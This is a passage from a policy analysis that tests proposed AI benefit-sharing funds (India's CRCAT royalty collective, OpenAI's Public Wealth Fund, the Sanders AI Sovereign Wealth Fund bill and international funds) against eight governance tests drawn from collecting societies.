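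There may be only one serious bidder, because the incumbent knows the data best and preparing a bid is expensive. Under American law, if no candidate meets all the criteria, the Copyright Office chooses whichever body "most nearly fits" them. This avoids a gap in payments but could leave a poor operator in place. The regulator could attract more bidders by paying part of their bidding costs and splitting the work, so that a firm could bid for matching alone. It should also keep an up-to-date copy of the database and test once a year whether another organisation could use it to make payments.

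A *sunset clause* is harsher, because the whole fund ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This forces a public debate about whether the fund is still worth having, but it also means AI developers could stop paying just by delaying a vote. Legislators might demand part of the money in exchange for renewing the fund, much as Alaska's dividend became part of the yearly budget negotiations. It would be safer to put an end date on the operator's contract and leave the recipients' entitlement in force. If legislators insist on a sunset clause for the fund itself, the law should at least keep the money already collected in a separate trust until its owners have had time to claim it.

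## Testing three proposed AI funds against the record

The large proposals for AI benefit-sharing funds exist only on paper, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to renew one. India may create a royalty collective for creators. In the United States, a senator and an AI company have each suggested a public fund that would own shares in AI companies. Researchers have described international funds that would share money with other countries. We can still check whether these designs address the problems that collecting societies ran into.

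### Eight tests

1. *Defined recipients.* The law names everyone with a claim and fixes each group's share.
2. *A way to find them.* The fund searches for people who haven't applied.
3. *A published formula.* Recipients can recalculate their own payments.
4. *A rule for leftovers.* Whoever decides when to stop searching gains nothing from the unclaimed money.
5. *Balanced control.* No group can outvote the others and take their money.
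6. *A cost limit.* The limit is a number and includes what partner organisations deduct.
7. *Protected assets.* Recipients' money stays apart from the operator's own, under written investment limits.
8. *Outside review.* An independent body can order corrections, and complaining about a small sum is cheap.

Passing a test shows only that a fund has the rule, not that the fund will follow it. Kenya's 30% limit would pass the test on costs, yet MCSK reportedly spent far more. Failing a test is more informative, because people who profit from a missing safeguard may be able to vote against adding it later.

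### India's royalty collective

In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) formed a committee on AI and copyright. The committee's proposal appeared that December in DPIIT's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025). It would let developers train AI systems on any lawfully obtained copyrighted work in return for royalties. Copyright owners "will not have the option to withhold their works". A developer would still need a subscription to get behind a newspaper's paywall, but could then train on the articles without the newspaper's permission.

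Neither side had wanted a compulsory licence. The content industry's representatives all asked for voluntary licences, and most technology companies asked for a right to train for free. The committee thought voluntary licences were impractical because the internet may contain works by a billion owners. It also rejected an opt-out, because many small creators, unlike big media companies, wouldn't know how to use it. These are good reasons for a compulsory licence, but an unhappy author could not leave the scheme.

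Developers would pay nothing while they trained a system. Once the system earned money, they would pay a percentage of their gross global revenue from it every year, including for systems already on the market. A new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money. A government committee of officials and experts, with one member from CRCAT and one from the developers, would set the rate and review it every three years. Courts could also review the rate.

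The working paper gives no rate, though it cites a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay 2% of their advertising revenue for music. If the rate were 2% of global revenue, a foreign developer that makes 5% of its sales in India would owe the equivalent of 40% of its Indian revenue, and it might prefer to leave the country. If 20 countries copied the rule, they would together take 40% of its worldwide revenue.

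### From CRCAT to the author

CRCAT's members would be organisations, one for each class of work, such as music, films or literature. CRCAT would divide each developer's payment among the classes according to how much of each the developer had used, but the working paper doesn't define "how much". Suppose a developer trains on a million novels of 0.6 megabytes each and 1,000 films of 2,000 megabytes each. The films would get 77% of the money if CRCAT measured use by file size, but only 0.1% if it counted works.

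Each member society would then write its own distribution key. The society could pay the same amount for every registered work or base payment on an estimate of each work's value. The working paper gives an example of such an estimate, a score based 40% on website traffic, 30% on licensing and 30% on citations, awards and social media. The highest-scoring works would share 60% of the money, a middle group 30% and the others 10%.

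Suppose a society has 10 million rupees to divide among 1,000 top works, 3,000 middle ones and 6,000 others. Each top work earns 6,000 rupees, each middle one 1,000 and each of the others about 167. Somebody whose work just missed the top group could get six times as much by buying website traffic. DPIIT also acknowledges that such a score would reflect a work's general standing, not what it added to an AI system.

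Equal payments for each work have a different weakness. Developers would disclose the categories, sources and nature of their training data, but apparently not individual titles, because the committee wanted to limit their paperwork. A society would therefore often pay for a registered work without knowing whether any developer had used it. The working paper tells societies to filter out fake and duplicate works, but an AI-written poem may be neither, so somebody could register 10,000 of them and might be paid for each.

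The rules on unclaimed money do not cover most of the people likely to lose it. If a class of work has no society, CRCAT would hold its share for three years. A society formed in that time could claim the money. Otherwise, the money would go into a welfare fund that could pay for studios, equipment or training for creators in that class.

In classes that do have a society, only people who register their works would get paid. Suppose a society has 100 million rupees to distribute for a million books that developers used, and owners have registered 100,000 of them. Each registered book earns 1,000 rupees, instead of the 100 it would earn if every book were registered. The society has paid out everything, so it has no unclaimed money to report, and its members would lose money by persuading other authors to register.

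Authors could register without joining a society, and the public database would help them spot false claims. But each society would approve its formula by simple majority at a general meeting, so registered non-members would presumably have no vote on it. The working paper also gives both creators and copyright owners a right to payment without fixing their shares, which could cause the same dispute between authors and publishers as at VG WORT.

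Each society would have representatives on CRCAT's board, and the government would nominate people for classes of works that have no society. India's registered copyright societies must have equal numbers of authors and owners on their governing bodies, as Parliament required in its reform of IPRS. But India has only four registered societies, and CRCAT could admit other non-profit organisations on conditions the government has yet to write. Unless those conditions include equal seats for authors and owners, companies could control some of CRCAT's members.

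The money would pass through two organisations, and the working paper sets no limit on what either may deduct. If each took 15%, about 72 of every 100 rupees would reach authors. The paper also sets no rules for investing the money CRCAT holds. CRCAT and each society would have a grievance cell with a deadline for resolving complaints, and courts could review the decisions. An author with 1,000 rupees at stake would need somebody independent to turn to before going to court.

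### Criticism, a court order and a delay

The advocacy group CUTS International responded to the plan in February 2026. Banerjee (2026), in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, warns that charging a share of revenue could be a "blunt economic instrument", because AI often makes other work more productive without directly earning money. For example, a bank that trained a model for its own staff might owe nothing, while a start-up selling a similar model would have to pay.

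Banerjee also argues that money collected through intermediaries doesn't always reach individual creators, that India's experience with collective rights management has been mixed, and that complicated uniform rules tend to suit large companies. DPIIT should therefore assess the likely effects before it writes one model into law.

The history of IPRS supports the doubts about intermediaries, but CUTS's alternative is less convincing. CUTS wants better disclosure, standard contracts and cheap arbitration so that creators can license their work voluntarily. That would suit a newspaper group with an archive to sell, but a poet with three published poems would face the problem Bourget had with the cafés, because no developer would take the time to negotiate for so few works.

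In July 2026 the Delhi High Court weakened the legal case for paying royalties at all. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles and wanted an injunction while the case continued. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal refused. Bansal held provisionally that OpenAI's training counted as fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law. He reasoned that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources.

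CRCAT would offer a single licence, so the economic argument hardly counts against it. The finding on fair dealing matters more, because developers have less reason to accept a royalty if training is already lawful. The finding doesn't establish that they never need a licence, however. Parliament could still create a new right to payment, as the German parliament eventually did for publishers.

ANI appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not American-style fair use (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). The court issued notice on the appeal on 15 September (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*, 2026) and does not seem to have decided it since.

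The government had promised the committee's second working paper by February 2026, but it was still not ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The paper is supposed to cover whether AI-generated works can have copyright, so it might settle whether those 10,000 poems could earn royalties.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

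In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give "every citizen", including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that it would hold diversified, long-term assets in AI companies and the broader economy.

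Tech Policy Press criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague, which seems fair because it is unclear who would run the fund, how it would calculate payments or how much it could spend on itself. It also matters whether the government would buy the shares or companies would donate them, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in that choice. If the government bought $100 billion of shares and they halved in value, taxpayers would lose $50 billion, while the companies that sold them would keep the full price. Taxpayers would have no purchase price to lose if companies donated the shares.

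OpenAI has since paid for research but hasn't published a fuller design. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August totalling $1 million for 14 projects. One will compare public wealth funds with employee ownership, pension-based ownership and other models. The projects last six months and will report in 2027.

### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, payable in new shares, enough to give the government 50% of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. If it later gave shares to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

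Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that the universe of AI companies is "massive". The bill does cover more than AI models, including chips, data centres and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, and the government would take shares only in the AI part.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and says a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. But the bill lets Congress spend the 5%, less "reasonable costs", on health care, education, housing and the environment as well as on direct payments, so it doesn't guarantee anyone that amount. Congress could cut the dividend in any year, as Alaska's politicians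 did.

The bill also leaves open where the cash would come from. Payouts can't require the fund to sell shares. If AI companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $206 a person. The other $280 billion would have to come from voluntary share sales or another source.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose its seven members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from one party. Commissioners and their immediate families could not own shares in the companies concerned, and nobody could join within two years of working for one. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

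These conflict rules are stricter than those at most collecting societies, where directors can receive royalties themselves. But the clause on commissioners' terms doesn't stagger them, so one president could choose all seven at once. The people who receive the money would have no seats of their own, although one commissioner would represent labour.

The commission would put representatives on company boards and publish its votes every quarter. The representatives would promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that government directors would have perverse incentives and could slow innovation. The bill at least addresses the danger that a public owner would favour weak safety rules because they raise profits. But if returns were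 poor, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was caution or bad management.

Sanders's proposed fund would own half the companies' shares, so it would bear half of any loss in their value. His office's statement that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not is therefore misleading. If the shares halved in price, the 5% payout would drop to about $515 a person. The bill bases each payout on the average value over a single year, so a crash would quickly reduce payments. The Treasury Secretary would also value companies with no market price, and a generous valuation before an election could raise that year's payment.

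A section-by-section summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a useful check. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI goods or services would have to report the purchases to the tax authority, so the government could compare what companies declared with what their customers paid. A royalty fund could use the same rule to check developers' revenue.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and no committee seems to have acted on it since. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders or another member will have to reintroduce it.

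### Funds that pay governments

Clare, Manning and Dennis, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe ways to share AI's benefits among countries but don't design a complete fund. Their work could lead to several kinds of fund, and the results of most of the eight tests would depend on who received the money within each country.

Paying governments is easy, but some of the money may never reach their people. Suppose a fund has $10 for each person in a poor country. Paying people directly costs $1.50 each, so they receive $8.50. If the fund pays the government instead and a fifth of the money disappears, people get $8 worth of benefit. If only a tenth disappears, they get $9 worth, and paying the government is better. The fund would have to measure these losses in each country, and a government would be less likely to help if it had more to hide.

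Even an honest government might spend the money on something its citizens don't want. That may be acceptable if voters can remove the government. In a dictatorship, the payment could help keep the government in power. The fund could instead pay through charities or local clinics, but the government might block them.

Donor countries might suspend payments to a country that broke their conditions on AI safety. Its citizens would then lose money over a decision they had no part in. The fund would need to hear complaints from people as well as governments, since people may be complaining about their own government. The World Bank's Inspection Panel has heard complaints since the 1990s from people who say the bank's projects have harmed them.

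These ideas are still at the research stage. One of OpenAI's August grants went to the Windfall Trust, which will start an international working group on economic preparedness and coordination.

### How the designs compare

"Open" means that the design leaves the matter undecided or that no detail seems to be available.

| Test | India's CRCAT | OpenAI's fund | Sanders bill | International funds |
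|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined recipients | Partly: no fixed shares for creators and owners | Partly: every citizen, but no amount | Partly: Congress decides who gets what | Partly: countries, but not necessarily their people |
| A way to find them | No: people must register | Open | Open | Partly: easy only for governments |
| A published formula | Partly: each society chooses its own | Open | Partly: 5% in total, individual payments open | Open |
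| A rule for leftovers | Partly: only for classes without a society | Open | Open | Open |
| Balanced control | Partly: mixed board, weak position for non-members | Open | Partly: strict conflict rules, no seats for recipients | Open |
| A cost limit | Open | Open | No: "reasonable costs" only | Open |
| Protected assets | Open | Partly: diversified | Partly: separate trust fund, but one industry | Open |
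| Outside review | Partly: grievance cells and courts | Open | Partly: published votes, payment complaints open | Open |

None of the three designs fully passes any test, but the documents are at very different stages. DPIIT published a consultation paper and expects the government to write detailed rules later. OpenAI's column is nearly empty because its idea is undeveloped, and a finished version might do better than either CRCAT or the Sanders bill. A missing cost limit is more worrying in a bill, because Congress could pass the bill as it stands.

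Some of the gaps would also be harder to close than others. Parliament could add a cost limit to CRCAT in one sentence. Paying authors who haven't registered would be much harder, because CRCAT would have to hold back part of the money and search for them, and registered authors would receive less in the meantime.

### Is a collecting society the right comparison?

A critic could object that a state fund holding AI shares is much more like a pension fund or an oil fund than a royalty society. It has no songs to identify and no usage logs. If it pays everyone the same amount, there are no payout weights to manipulate, so a scheme like the one on Spanish night-time television would be impossible.

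The objection is right about those tasks. PRS's trouble with missing setlists and the difficulty of measuring what a novel contributed to a language model are not reasons to doubt the Sanders bill. But both matter a good deal to CRCAT, which would face most of a collecting society's problems with less information about how works are used.

Other lessons still apply because they concern pooling money for many people, whatever its source. Alaska's dividend and the study of American pension boards suggest that state funds have had some of the same problems. A pension fund can also lose money on one bad investment, as SIAE did. The tests for control, costs, protected assets and outside review would therefore make sense even without the evidence from collecting societies.

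The test for leftovers still applies too. If the Sanders fund paid $1,030 per person but missed 5% of the population, about $17.5 billion would go unpaid every year. Congress could be tempted to spend it elsewhere, and the people most likely to miss out, such as those with no fixed address, would have little power to object.

The Sanders fund looks worse in some respects when compared with pension and oil funds. A retired worker usually has a legal claim to a pension of a set amount, whereas the bill gives Americans no claim to a particular payment. Norway invests its oil money abroad and across many industries, so that a fall in the oil price doesn't also wipe out its savings. The Sanders fund would hold shares in the same industry that supplied its money.

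The critic is right, though, that an AI fund would attract more public attention than a collecting society. Few writers study ALCS's accounts over a payment of £40, but millions of people would notice if a $1,000 dividend failed to arrive. Newspapers and opposition politicians would also follow a $7 trillion fund closely. This attention makes hidden waste less likely, though it didn't prevent cuts to Alaska's dividend.

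Foreign aid is probably a better guide than royalties or pensions for a fund that pays countries. Collecting societies offer a narrower warning about intermediaries. Authors in the Anthropic settlement could object to a publisher's claim because they could see it. To object to their government's conduct, a citizen would likewise need to know that it had received $10 on their behalf.
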